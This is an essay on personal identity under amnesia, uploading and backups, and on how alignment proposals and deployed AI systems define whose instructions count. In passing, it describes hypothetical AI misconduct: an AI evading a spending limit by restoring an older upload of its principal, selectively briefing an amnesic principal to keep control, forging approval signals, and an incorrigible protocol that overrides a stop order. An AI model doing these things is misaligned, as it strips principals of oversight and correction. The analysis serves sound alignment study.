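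The notes suggest letting chains run in both directions, so one could go back from the patient to the younger woman and then forward to the founder of the fund. But the same kind of chain would connect an original with her upload after a nondestructive scan. A psychological theorist can avoid this problem by counting connections besides memories, and studies of amnesic patients suggest that many of these survive.

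The patient known as K.C. had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he lost his *episodic* memory, the ability to re-experience any event from his life. His *semantic* memory, or knowledge of facts, was relatively intact for what he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself. His intelligence, language, working memory and ability to plan and control his actions were also intact. A viral infection destroyed Clive Wearing's hippocampus and left him profoundly amnesic, but *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes his semantic memory as largely unaffected too.

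K.C. changed from an extroverted thrill-seeker into a quiet, reserved man. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* reports that he could still update his knowledge of his own traits, whereas K.R., a patient with Alzheimer's disease whose semantic memory was also failing, could not. Apparently, a person can know her current traits without remembering how they changed.

W.J., a student who had a head injury during her first year at university, is a closer match for Ada because her amnesia covered a limited period. Five days after the injury, she could not recall any events from the previous six months. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* discusses her among several patients whose loss of episodic memory had no real effect on how they judged their own character. Six months is much less than Ada's ten years, though, and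 W.J.'s amnesia was temporary. Ada has also lost facts that K.C. would have kept, such as the fund's existence.

She would probably still be above Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness. For her to fall below it, the illness would have to remove more than half of the connections that normally hold from one day to the next, and memories of one decade are only some of these. For example, if ten years of reading applications have made her suspicious of grand promises, she may remain suspicious without knowing why.

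The upload shares many beliefs with Ada as she was last month, but only because both got them from the younger Ada, as two sisters might both learn a recipe from their mother. It holds no belief *because* the founder of the fund held it, so by the causal definition of connectedness, there are no direct connections from the founder to the upload.

A psychological theorist who accepts any reliable cause of continuity can still call the upload Ada. The upload is continuous with the younger Ada, and nobody else is when it starts, so it is the younger Ada. The founder was also the younger Ada, so by transitivity the upload is the founder. The inference is valid, but the upload inherits nothing from Ada as she was when she set up the fund.

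### Restoring a mind from an old backup

Parfit experienced a small-scale version of this gap. *Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) quotes his account of taking sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour but later erase the memory of the second half-hour. If Parfit solved a practical problem during that half-hour, forming an intention was not enough, so he had to write himself a letter. He once found one underneath his razor. The AI's standing instructions would serve the upload as a letter from the founder, containing decisions that the upload, like Parfit, would not remember.

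Parfit did not think losing half an hour mattered much. He also thought being outlived by a replica was about as good as ordinary survival if the replica matched him as he had been ten days before, but not nearly as good if the two had lived apart for forty years. A gap of ten years falls somewhere in between.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) considers such gaps in a world of conscious AI persons. One of them, Shriya, makes a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later a new Shriya is restored from a backup made in March. It seems to her that she has just slept for five months, and she will have to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to a video game character who "dies" and returns to the last save point. Restoring her from a ten-year-old backup would involve a greater loss, and restoring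 her from one made when she was five would be much more like death. He concludes that "death" and "same person" would become matters of degree.

In the story, the new Shriya keeps the old one's possessions, but it is less clear whether she must keep the old one's promises. If the old Shriya agreed in July to lecture in China, perhaps the new one should go, but perhaps not if the backup were five years old. Keeping the possessions without the promises would work badly for a research fund, where much of the money may already be promised. If the upload could keep the fund but disown the last decade's grants, laboratories would go unpaid because of a faulty recording. It would be fairer for the upload to take the fund with its commitments, as heirs take an estate after its debts are paid.

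Schwitzgebel also gives the new Shriya an argument that she is not guilty of a crime committed in July. If someone had immediately installed the March backup in a second body, that second Shriya would not be responsible for what the first one did in July. The actual case differs only in that the backup spent some months in storage. The same argument weakens the upload's claim to Ada's fund. If the laboratory had run the scan ten years ago, the upload would have had its own career and no claim to a fund that Ada set up later. A closest-continuer theorist can reply that Ada is now gone, so nobody else has a better claim to be her. But her death does not explain how the upload could have set up the fund.

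A commenter on the essay objected that this argument would let Shriya commit crimes and then escape punishment by restoring herself, which resembles Walker's point about McCoy. That is a good reason to make the new Shriya liable. Authority over an AI creates a different opportunity for abuse, because whoever chooses the backup also chooses which decisions the principal forgets. If Ada had tightened her AI's spending limit last year, the AI could escape the limit by restoring an upload of her made before the change and asking it for new instructions. A rule for restoring backups would have to stop the AI from choosing the backup, and keep in force any limits written after the backup was made.

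### How other people see the patient

On narrative theories, it matters how much of her story Ada can recover. *Focal Retrograde Amnesia* describes a young man who had lost all his personal memories from before his illness. He could recount episodes that his parents and friends had told him about, but without the details people normally remember. Ada could likewise learn from her colleagues why she had founded the fund, and might come to endorse the reasons as her own. The upload could learn the same story from them, so retelling favours neither the patient nor the upload. Schechtman's person-life view favours the patient, because Ada's family and bank never stopped dealing with her, while they would have to decide whether to accept the upload.

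*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) provides some evidence about how families respond to such losses. It studied three diseases that damage different abilities. Alzheimer's disease strongly affects memory, while frontotemporal dementia tends to change moral traits such as honesty and compassion. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, so it served as a control. The study had 248 participants. They were patients' relatives recruited through online support networks, according to The New Republic's *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*, and Scientific American reports that most were the patients' spouses or partners.

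*Neurodegeneration and Identity* used participants' answers to measure how far each patient still seemed to be the same person. In its statistical models, damage to moral traits was the main influence on these judgments, and amnesia and other cognitive problems had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia accordingly had the greatest effect of the three diseases. Strohminger told the Association for Psychological Science that even large changes may leave a patient familiar to people around her, but that damage to her moral faculties can make her unrecognisable.

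People in earlier experiments only imagined such changes, so answers from people who lived with them are valuable. But members of support networks may not be typical of families, and the study does not show that memory is irrelevant to persistence. The participants were answering what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the characterization question. For example, a husband who says that his wife has become a stranger is describing how she has changed, and he still refers to her as his wife.

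The study is therefore better evidence of how Ada's family would treat her than of who she is. They would probably still recognise a kind and honest Ada who had forgotten ten years. They might even find the upload familiar, if her moral character had changed little since the scan. But basing a rule about authority on these reactions would be a mistake. Ada could become so callous that her husband no longer recognised her, yet still remember every grant, and her AI would have no right to lock her out of the fund because of his reaction.

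### Total amnesia

K.C. and Clive Wearing could both still talk. The MIT notes describe a hypothetical "super-amnesiac" who has also forgotten every fact, every skill and everything she wanted. She could not speak or think, and the notes raise the question of whether she would be the same person, or a person at all. Suppose this happened to Ada permanently, but her brain could still produce simple sensations.

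| Theory | Ada, missing ten years | Upload from the ten-year-old scan | Ada, with total amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke's text | Same human being, but not the person who founded the fund | Not the person who founded the fund | Same human being, but not the same person |
| Psychological continuity with its normal cause | Ada | Not Ada | Not Ada |
| Psychological continuity with any reliable cause | Ada | Ada, by way of the younger Ada | Not Ada |
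| Organism and body theories | Ada | Not Ada | Ada |
| Brain theory | Ada | Not Ada | Ada |
| Schechtman's person-life view | Ada | Depends on how others respond | Ada, while others keep her place |

The theories disagree most about total amnesia in a living person. Williams's torture case suggests that Ada would have reason to fear pain inflicted after such a loss, which supports the physical theories. Someone who thinks a person is essentially a thinker will find it hard to see what is left of Ada.

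The disagreement makes little difference to authority, because a patient who cannot think or speak cannot give orders. It matters much more to her welfare. If the patient is still Ada, her AI should presumably protect the money that pays for her care, but if Ada has ceased to exist, that money may belong to her heirs. Authority would become an issue again if the patient relearned to speak and acquired new values, because organism theorists would say Ada had recovered, while psychological theorists would say someone new had grown up in her body.

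Amnesia would leave less reason to identify an upload with Ada than to identify the biological Ada as herself. If someone erased everything the upload had inherited from her, psychological theorists would no longer have a reason to call it Ada, and physical theorists would not have considered it Ada even before the erasure.

### Identity, capacity and knowledge

Amnesia could affect Ada's authority in three ways. It might make her a different person from the founder, take away her capacity to decide, or merely make her forget her earlier instructions. These losses can occur separately. For example, a delirious Ada might remember the fund perfectly but be unable to make a sound decision about it, and the upload can reason as well as Ada could but may not be her.

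In *Consent without memory*, Craver and Rosenbaum (2018) ask what episodic memory contributes to the capacity to consent, for example to taking part in an experiment. The question arises because patients like K.C. can lack episodic memory while their other abilities remain normal. One worry is that such patients have trouble thinking about their own futures. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that K.C. seemed unable to imagine his. When H.M., another patient with severe amnesia, was asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial", which would be a poor basis for planning three years of grants.

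But the evidence about H.M.'s view of his own future is anecdotal, and Craver disputes the common claim that people with episodic amnesia are "stuck in time". He told Washington University in St. Louis that researchers had made such claims without testing what the patients know about time. Ada can also still draw on her earlier memories. Her doctors would have to test whether she can understand and weigh a decision, rather than infer this from the size of her memory gap.

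Agency law distinguishes a principal's capacity from her existence, but losing either has sometimes had the same effect. Under the previous Restatement, quoted in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, a principal's incapacity generally affected the agent's authority in the same way as her death, for as long as the incapacity lasted. Meiklejohn, writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, explains such a rule by saying that a principal must be able to understand what the agent does and approve or disapprove of it.

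The American Law Institute's current rule, section 3.08, is narrower. If a principal loses the capacity "to do an act", the agent loses its authority to do that act, but only once the agent has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that someone with legal power to decide has found the principal incapable. A principal can also state in writing that the agent's authority will continue despite her incapacity, or that it will begin only when she becomes incapable.

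By analogy, Ada's puzzled message would not end her AI's authority. She has forgotten the fund, but she can still approve or disapprove of what the AI has done if someone shows her the records. She could also dismiss the AI that afternoon, because under section 3.10 a principal revokes an agent's authority by telling the agent it is revoked, and the rule does not require her to remember granting it.

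If her illness had permanently destroyed her capacity to manage money, the default rule would take away the AI's power to spend it. This safeguard is useful because an AI would otherwise gain freedom whenever its principal became unable to supervise it. The rule is little help with the upload, because nobody disputes the upload's capacity.

Ignorance is easier to remedy than incapacity, but relying on the AI to inform Ada gives it a great deal of influence. After the illness, it knows more about her last ten years than she does, and it could tell her only about the decisions that favoured keeping it in charge. The Institute addresses a comparable danger by requiring an agent with a conflict of interest who wants the principal's consent to disclose the material facts it knows, unless she has indicated that she already knows them or does not want to know them. Ada's AI obviously has such a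 conflict when it advises her on whether to keep it. Before her illness, it could reasonably have left out what she had told it herself. Now it would have to include those facts too, starting with any limits she had placed on its spending.

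## How alignment proposals and deployed systems define the principal

Designers of AI systems have rarely specified what it takes for a principal to persist. Their designs still affect Ada, because any rule for identifying the person an AI serves will include some of her possible successors and exclude others.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that adopts a better model of the world, or *ontology*, when its goal refers to things in the old one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may contain no atoms in the old sense, so the agent can't tell what its goal requires until it translates the goal into the new model's terms.

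De Blanc's translation runs from the new model to the old one. Let U give the value of each state in the old model, and let φ assign to each new state s a probability distribution over old states o. The value of the new state is then

V(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o).

To choose φ, a computer also constructs a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps until each model simulates the other as closely as possible. The two models should predict the same results of actions and the same observations for the agent.

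De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers that it has five. The best of ten searches matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old interior squares. The agent placed no value on either of those interior squares, so it still headed for the right-hand end despite the split.

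A similar split could do more harm in Ada's case. Suppose the AI's old model has one variable, "Ada," with three values: she wants to pay a grant, she wants to refuse it, or she is dead. The AI scores 1 for doing what she wants, or for keeping the money if she is dead, and 0 otherwise. Its new model describes her brain separately from her memories and character, which could now run on a computer. There are at least two ways to translate the new states into the old ones.

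| New state | Body map | Mind map |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain, wants to pay | Ada wants to pay | Ada wants to pay |
| Living brain, wants to refuse | Ada wants to refuse | Ada wants to refuse |
| Brain destroyed, nothing running | Ada is dead | Ada is dead |
| Brain destroyed, upload wants to pay | Ada is dead | Ada wants to pay |
| Brain destroyed, upload wants to refuse | Ada is dead | Ada wants to refuse |

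All the AI's past observations of Ada belong in the first two rows, and it has learned about the third from other people's deaths. The maps agree on those three rows, so the AI cannot use past data to choose between the maps. If φ divided the fourth row equally between "wants to pay" and "dead", paying and holding the money would each be worth 0.5, and the AI would be indifferent about whether to pay a large grant.

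De Blanc's method might not divide the row equally, because it also compares observations. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)],

where P is what the new model predicts and Q is what the translation predicts. If Q gives no chance to something that P says can happen, the divergence is infinite. Suppose the AI knows Ada only through her e-mails, and its old model gives no chance of an e-mail from a dead woman. The body map translates an upload that writes e-mails into a dead woman who never does, so it fails completely and the mind map wins.

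Suppose the AI also receives data from Ada's watch, which detects no pulse. The mind map fails too, because it translates the upload into a living woman, who would have a pulse. If the old model used very small probabilities instead of zeros, the answer could depend on whether it gave a lower probability to an e-mail from a dead woman or to a living woman without a pulse. Nobody would have chosen those numbers with uploading in mind. The answer could also depend on whether Ada had bought a watch, which seems irrelevant to who she is. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it.

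An agent could avoid translation if its goal referred only to its own observations. For example, Ada's AI might score a point for every approving message signed with her name, regardless of the sender. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the agent may learn to manipulate the signal, as Ada's AI could by writing the messages itself.

### A human player with no conditions for survival

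An assistance game doesn't require designers to describe a person's goal in advance. In the best-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a human and a robot share the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows and that stays the same throughout the game. If we leave out changes in their surroundings, the robot learns about θ from the human's actions a₁ to aₙ by Bayes' rule:

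P(θ | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ) × … × P(aₙ | θ).

The formula assumes that the robot already knows which actions are the human's. "The human" is a position in the game, and the game doesn't specify when its occupant ceases to exist or who may take over the position.

After Ada's nondestructive scan, she tells the AI to refuse a grant and the upload tells it to pay. Suppose the AI starts out giving each answer a 50% chance of being what the human wants, and expects the human to send the right instruction 90% of the time. If its designers count only Ada's messages as the human's, the AI becomes 90% confident that it should refuse, and if they count only the upload's, it becomes 90% confident that it should pay. If they count both, each answer gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, and the AI is back at 50%. It would conclude that one person had made a mistake, although there were two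 people and each knew what they wanted.

The designers therefore need to decide who counts as the human before the AI can learn anything from the game. They would also need to revise the assumption that θ never changes. Under that assumption, if the upload gradually came to prefer large projects, the AI would treat the upload's later messages as evidence of what an unchanging person had wanted all along.

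The essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that a successful assistance game might produce an upload. To predict Ada's preferences across many unfamiliar tasks, an AI might need a model of her detailed enough to be a full emulation. This is speculative, and the essay does not prove that a less detailed model would fail. But if it is right, the AI could end up containing a copy of its principal without anyone having scanned her.

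In the essay's proposal, the emulation is the agent and the original person is its principal. The essay argues that some people's emulations would faithfully pursue what their originals wanted before uploading, although an emulation would tend to drift away from the original unless it kept studying her. It also identifies a difficulty with wishes that refer to oneself, such as the writer's own wish to spend ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, which is different from wanting someone to solve them. Similarly, if Ada wanted to run the fund *herself*, her emulation would have to work out whether running it on her behalf fulfilled her wish.

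### How PreDCA finds its user

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a protocol that, unlike an assistance game, includes a procedure for finding the human. It relies on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a mathematical theory in which an AI describes the universe, including itself, from the outside and considers which computations the universe is running. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, explains how the AI would recognise a running program. If a robot would move left when a program's output was 0 and right when it was 1, the program is running somewhere in the robot's world.

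Next, the AI works out which programs are agents and what they want. For each possible utility function U, it asks how likely a randomly chosen policy would be to do at least as well as the agent's own policy. If this probability is p, the agent's score is

−log₂(p) − K(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Suppose Ada has made ten yes-or-no decisions, and only her actual sequence, out of 1,024 possible ones, fully serves the aim of funding small projects. Then −log₂(p) is 10. If the aim takes 6 bits to describe, the score is 4. The aim of making exactly those ten decisions fits equally well, but writing it down takes about 10 bits, so its score is only about 0. Soto gives the example of a shopper who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. "Pick red things" explains her choices better than a list of what she picked.

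The protocol then has three steps.

1. *Precursor detection.* The AI looks for every agent that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Ada qualifies, but so does a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable. Soto adds distant aliens, who could have invaded long ago.
2. *Classification.* The AI removes the cat and the aliens, perhaps with the help of a rough scientific model of what a human is.
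3. *Assistance.* It infers what the remaining human wanted from her actions before the AI existed, and pursues that.

Many humans could have prevented the AI from existing, so Kosoy also suggests a way to single out its user. The AI imagines taking random actions X and asks how much another agent's observations Y would reveal about them. The measure is *mutual information*,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

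where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | Y) is what remains after someone observes Y. If the AI displays one of 256 equally likely symbols and Ada reads it, the mutual information is 8 bits. A colleague who learns only whether the symbol was in the first or second half of the list gets 1 bit. The user must also be able to affect the AI, and the influence in both directions must be quick. Roughly, the user is the precursor with the shortest causal loop to and from the AI.

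This procedure would probably identify Ada if she was sitting at the terminal when the AI started. But if she had hired a contractor to start it, the procedure might select him instead, since the person causally closest to the AI need not be the one with title to the fund.

### What PreDCA implies for uploads

The AI searches for precursors without assuming what it will do, so the search leaves out any program that runs only if the AI chooses a certain action. If the AI paid a laboratory to upload Ada, the search could not identify the upload as its user. Kosoy included precursor detection partly because an AI could otherwise create a compliant new agent and count it as the user. Precursor detection is a good safeguard against an AI that makes several copies of Ada and obeys the most agreeable one.

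An upload that Ada arranged herself would also start too late to have prevented the AI from existing. However, agents in Kosoy's theory are programs, and an accurate upload might run the same program as Ada's brain. The theory might then count Ada and the upload as one agent running in two places, much as Walker counts them as two tokens of one type. The upload would still have no authority, because the AI bases its goal on Ada's life before the AI started.

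After a nondestructive scan, neither the woman at home nor the upload could give the AI a new goal. After her illness, the AI would go on serving what she wanted before the ten years she has forgotten. In effect, the principal is Ada up to a certain date. Later changes to her brain or memories can't change who she was then, so for this purpose the protocol doesn't require a theory of whether she persists.

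Whether Ada persists could still matter, depending on what she wanted. Suppose that before starting the AI, she wanted it always to obey her later self. To follow that wish after destructive uploading, the AI would have to decide whether the upload was her later self. If she had instead wanted someone with her knowledge and judgment to run the fund, the AI would not need to settle that question.

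Kosoy acknowledges that an AI following this protocol would be inherently "incorrigible". Once confident that it had correctly identified its precursors, it would defer to them only as far as the utility function it had inferred for them required. If Ada ordered it to stop, it could weigh her order against everything else she had wanted and carry on. This is a serious drawback if people need authority over an AI to protect against its mistakes, since a mistake about Ada's values could also lead the AI to ignore her attempt to correct it. Kosoy thinks tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could help. Soto mentions that success also requires that serving the values of people alive today leave room for moral development.

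### The 2023 version

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would still pursue the user's goals, but more effectively than she could. To let the AI identify the user, Kosoy imagines starting it up in a room where she must be the only other agent. The user reads the AI's output on a screen while it watches her through a camera. The AI then discards any hypothesis about the world that contains several users or none.

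This last rule could go badly wrong if a laboratory had scanned Ada before she started the AI, and she and her upload were both at the terminal. If the theory counted them as two users, the AI would discard the true description of its situation and plan with false ones. This would not happen if the theory counted them as two instances of one program, and so as a single user. Philosophers disagree about fission because of the same question of how to count copies.

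Kosoy also asks where the boundary of a human agent lies. The agent's inputs and outputs might be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the surface of the brain or the cortex. These options resemble the disagreement over whether Ada is an organism, a brain or something smaller. Kosoy hopes that a mathematical theory of agents will settle where the boundary is. Such a theory might well specify what an AI should model, but an animalist could accept the model and still deny that Ada is the thing inside the boundary.

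One argument in the 2023 version does depend on a view of identity. Kosoy conjectures that two agents who reason as the theory prescribes and share most of their evidence will reach similar beliefs. To support this, she imagines simulators who want to reproduce Alice's point of view. Alice watches Bob closely, so they have to simulate Bob as well, and Kosoy infers that Bob should expect to experience the simulation. That follows only if a computer running Bob's program gives *Bob* experiences. An animalist would expect the simulated man to be somebody else. Kosoy considers it unclear whether humans are the kind of agent the conjecture covers.

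She also considers letting the AI accept low-fidelity simulations of the user, in case simulators try to deceive it with one. This might help against such deception, but it would weaken the distinction between an emulation of Ada and a convincing chatbot.

Kosoy's definition of alignment suggests another way to deal with uncertainty about identity. She counts an AI as aligned if it does what is best by the user's utility function *and by the user's beliefs*, which it then updates on its own evidence. If several readings of "Ada" fit the AI's observations equally well, its initial preference between them should therefore come from Ada. If she started out thinking that she would survive as an upload, her AI would go on assuming so, and if she thought she was an organism, it would assume that the scan had killed her. This is an attractive way to treat her own plans, but she may never have formed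 an opinion, and some people hold contradictory opinions about identity.

The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism also could not account for a person's wish not to be copied. Its "monotonicity principle" prevented an agent from assigning negative value to running a computation. If Ada was horrified by unauthorised uploads, her AI would therefore have ignored that part of her values. In a later review of the 2023 essay, Kosoy describes a proposed solution and says the essay is still the best overview of the agenda. The other developments in the review are mostly about the mathematics of learning, and none changes how an AI would identify its user. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy writes that the best way to live is probably as uploads in virtual reality, which fits the theory's emphasis on computation.

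### Consulting a person from the past

PreDCA infers Ada's wants from her actions. Two other proposals are based on what she would have decided if she could have thought for much longer.

Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal for *indirect normativity* starts with a mathematical description of a particular person's brain and defines a hypothetical situation in which that person has enormous computing power and as much time as she needs to work out what the AI should value. The AI maximizes the utility function she would eventually write down. Nobody has to simulate this situation, because the AI can reason about what she would probably conclude, as a mathematician can reason about digits of π that nobody has calculated.

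Applied to Ada, the proposal would oddly give a hypothetical upload the final say over the AI's goals, while a real upload running in the laboratory would have no say unless the hypothetical one granted it. The proposal requires only that the hypothetical upload's conclusions be ones the AI should act on, not that the upload be numerically identical with Ada. A follower of Parfit and an animalist could agree that the AI should act on those conclusions. Another concern is that, after thousands of years of deliberation, the upload that writes the utility function might share very few beliefs or aims with the Ada whose brain was originally described.

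Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for *question-answer counterfactual interval*, allows less time for such drift. A person receives a file containing a question and saves an answer after a fixed interval, such as a day. The AI locates both files in its model of the past and works out what the answer would have been if the question had been different. One answer can lead to another question, so a chain of hypothetical days could produce a complete goal for the AI.

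Ada would need to persist for only a day at a time, and hardly any theory of identity would deny that she could. But each hypothetical day begins from the same morning, so she would remember nothing from the earlier hypothetical days. She would have to rely on notes in the question file, much as Parfit relied on the letter he found under his razor. A chain of answers might be coherent only if each Ada trusted notes from someone whose work she could not remember.

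Like PreDCA, both proposals derive the AI's goals from the person's state at some past time, so they still work after almost anything that happens to her later, including death, memory loss or being copied a hundred times. They also share PreDCA's main weakness, which is that nobody alive has the authority to correct the AI unless the past person would have wanted it to obey later orders.

### Principals in deployed systems

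Companies that run AI systems today mostly decide whose instructions the systems should follow by assigning roles. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. Anthropic announced the text in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*.

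Anthropic has the most authority. According to *Understanding Principals*, a chapter in an unofficial online edition of the constitution, the company's decisions are those made through its official processes for legitimate decision-making. This definition doesn't depend on whether any one person persists, since the company can outlast all its executives.

OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a model should follow developers and users unless their instructions fall into categories that require it to refuse or answer more safely. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, but users can override some defaults. For example, a user can generally get the model to set aside a default policy against abuse by asking it to make fun of them.

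If Ada's upload wrote to one of these systems through a user's account, the upload would be a user, and if it built its own product, it would be an operator or developer. The system would not first need to establish whether the upload was Ada or a new person. Ada would likewise remain a user after her amnesia, even though she could not remember opening the account. How a system could check who controls an account is a separate problem.

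Assigning authority by role does not remove the question of identity if an instruction names a particular person. Suppose Ada, acting as the developer, had written "Do what Ada says" into the system that manages her fund. After the scan, she and her upload both write to it as users. The chain of command ranks her original instruction above both their messages, but the model still has to determine which of them "Ada" refers to. OpenAI asks models to follow the spirit of higher-ranking instructions as well as the letter, so a model might interpret the instruction according to Ada's purpose. She presumably wanted to keep control of her fund, which favours the woman who was scanned. After destructive uploading, though, her purpose might not settle whether the upload should have control. An instruction to obey whoever directs the fund would avoid the difficulty.

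It is also unclear whether an upload could be one of the people who oversee an AI. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI systems, for example by telling it to stop. An upload of an Anthropic employee might have her knowledge and values, and the company might authorise it to do her job. Whether it counts as one of those humans depends on whether "human" means a member of a biological species or someone with a human mind. A company could settle that by rewriting the sentence, but it would still have to prevent the AI from accessing the computer that runs its overseer.

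## Which criterion an AI could check

An AI instructed to obey whoever directs the fund doesn't have to decide who Ada is, but it still has to find out whether a message comes from the director. An instruction to obey Ada herself is harder to follow, because the AI needs both evidence about the sender and a criterion that makes the evidence relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questions about evidence dominated English-language work on personal identity from the 1950s to the 1970s. One was whether a memory counts as evidence by itself, or only if someone can check it against physical facts.

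Memory questions and comparisons of behavior bear mainly on psychological continuity. Biometrics, such as face and fingerprint matches, bear on physical continuity. Recognition by other people matters most under Schechtman's person-life view. A cryptographic key shows only who holds it. A provenance record, which traces an upload's causal history to a particular brain, bears on several theories in different ways.

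| Evidence | What the AI would observe | What else could produce it | What uploading removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory questions | Correct answers about private events | Stolen records, or a model trained on them | Nothing, if the upload is accurate |
| Behavioral similarity | Ada's style, values and decisions | A language model trained on her messages | Her bodily habits, such as her walk |
| Biometrics and observation of a body | A matching face, or a body that never leaves view | Masks and forged video, or a twin after a gap | All of it |
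| Recognition by friends and institutions | People who vouch for her, and accounts open in her name | A good imitation, or friends who lie | Meetings in the flesh, and perhaps her legal status as living |
| Cryptographic key | A valid digital signature | Anyone else who has the key | A device she carried, but not a password she remembered |
| Provenance record | A signed history from brain to running program | A forged history, or a genuine one attached to another program | Nothing, because the record begins with the scan |

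### The duplicating machine

The encyclopedia describes a machine with an "in" box and an "out" box. Suppose Ada steps into the "in" box. The machine reads her complete physical and mental state and assembles a perfect duplicate in the "out" box. Ada briefly loses consciousness but is otherwise unharmed. Two women then wake up in identical surroundings with the same apparent memories, and each thinks, for the same reasons, that she is Ada. The technicians know which box is which but will never reveal it.

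Ada's AI could interview the original and the duplicate for a week without learning which was which. They are equally likely to say "I am Ada", so by Bayes' rule the statement doesn't change the odds. Questioning can expose a fraudster because he knows he is lying and may give himself away, but both women believe what they are saying.

A camera above the boxes would show which woman had stepped in, so an outside observer can know more about someone's past than she does. Most uploads would at least notice that they had no ordinary body. But if a laboratory started two uploads from one file, in identical virtual rooms, neither could tell which had started first.

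### Memory questions

Banks and government offices already have to check who is at the other end of a connection. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets rules for such checks. It prohibits services from verifying identity with knowledge-based questions, such as a request for a former address, though services may still use these questions to screen for fraud.

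Ada's AI could ask about conversations that only the two of them had. But it can check an answer only if it has a record of the correct one, and anyone who steals that record can pass. Ada has never mentioned her doubt about an applicant to anyone, so there is no record to steal, but the AI also has nothing to compare an answer with. Even the best question could only catch impostors. It couldn't settle whether Ada persists, since an accurate upload would pass and Ada after her amnesia would fail.

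Interviews can also help an impostor. In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, Zohny (2025) points out that an adversary could take an AI system trained to replicate a particular person, interview it at length, and train a new model on its replies. He adds that neither encryption nor keeping the system offline fully prevents this. Anyone who could question Ada's upload for long enough could build an imitation of it in the same way.

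### Imitations of particular people

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model and two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 Americans, in work now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). The simulations scored 85% on questions from a large social survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means they were 85% as accurate as the people themselves were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of her answers, a typical simulation would match about 68% of them. Simulations given only demographic facts, without the interviews, scored about 70%.

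*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives a similar figure, 87.7%, for simulations in another project, which collected more than 500 answers from each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited that project's participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared each person's answers with her simulation's. An accuracy of 1 would mean the two always agreed. If a person answered 5 on a seven-point scale and her simulation answered 6, that answer would score 0.833.

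| What the model had about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra data barely changed accuracy. It raised the correlation, which measures how well the simulations captured the differences between people, but only to a modest level. A model can therefore achieve high accuracy by predicting what people like Ada usually say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that a low average error on personality questionnaires is not by itself evidence that a model has captured the individual. Ada's AI would learn most from questions on which she disagrees with people of her age, education and politics.

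Conversation with someone who knows the person seems like a harder test. In *Who are you? The Personal Imitation Game* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with two friends, one of whom was pretending to be the other. The questioners picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be luck. Those who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average.

The team then built a program to imitate its lead author, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. In 7 of 10 rounds, his friends chose the program over a friend who was also imitating him. When the author took part, they chose him over the program in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The program ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now obsolete, so a current model could probably do better.

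Friends who caught the program noticed that it overused his emojis and repeated his catchphrases. One insulted it and grew suspicious when it did not push back. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The program received the same exchange but didn't respond to it. The rules barred direct questions about shared memories, so an AI that could ask such questions would have a better chance of telling the program from the author than these friends did.

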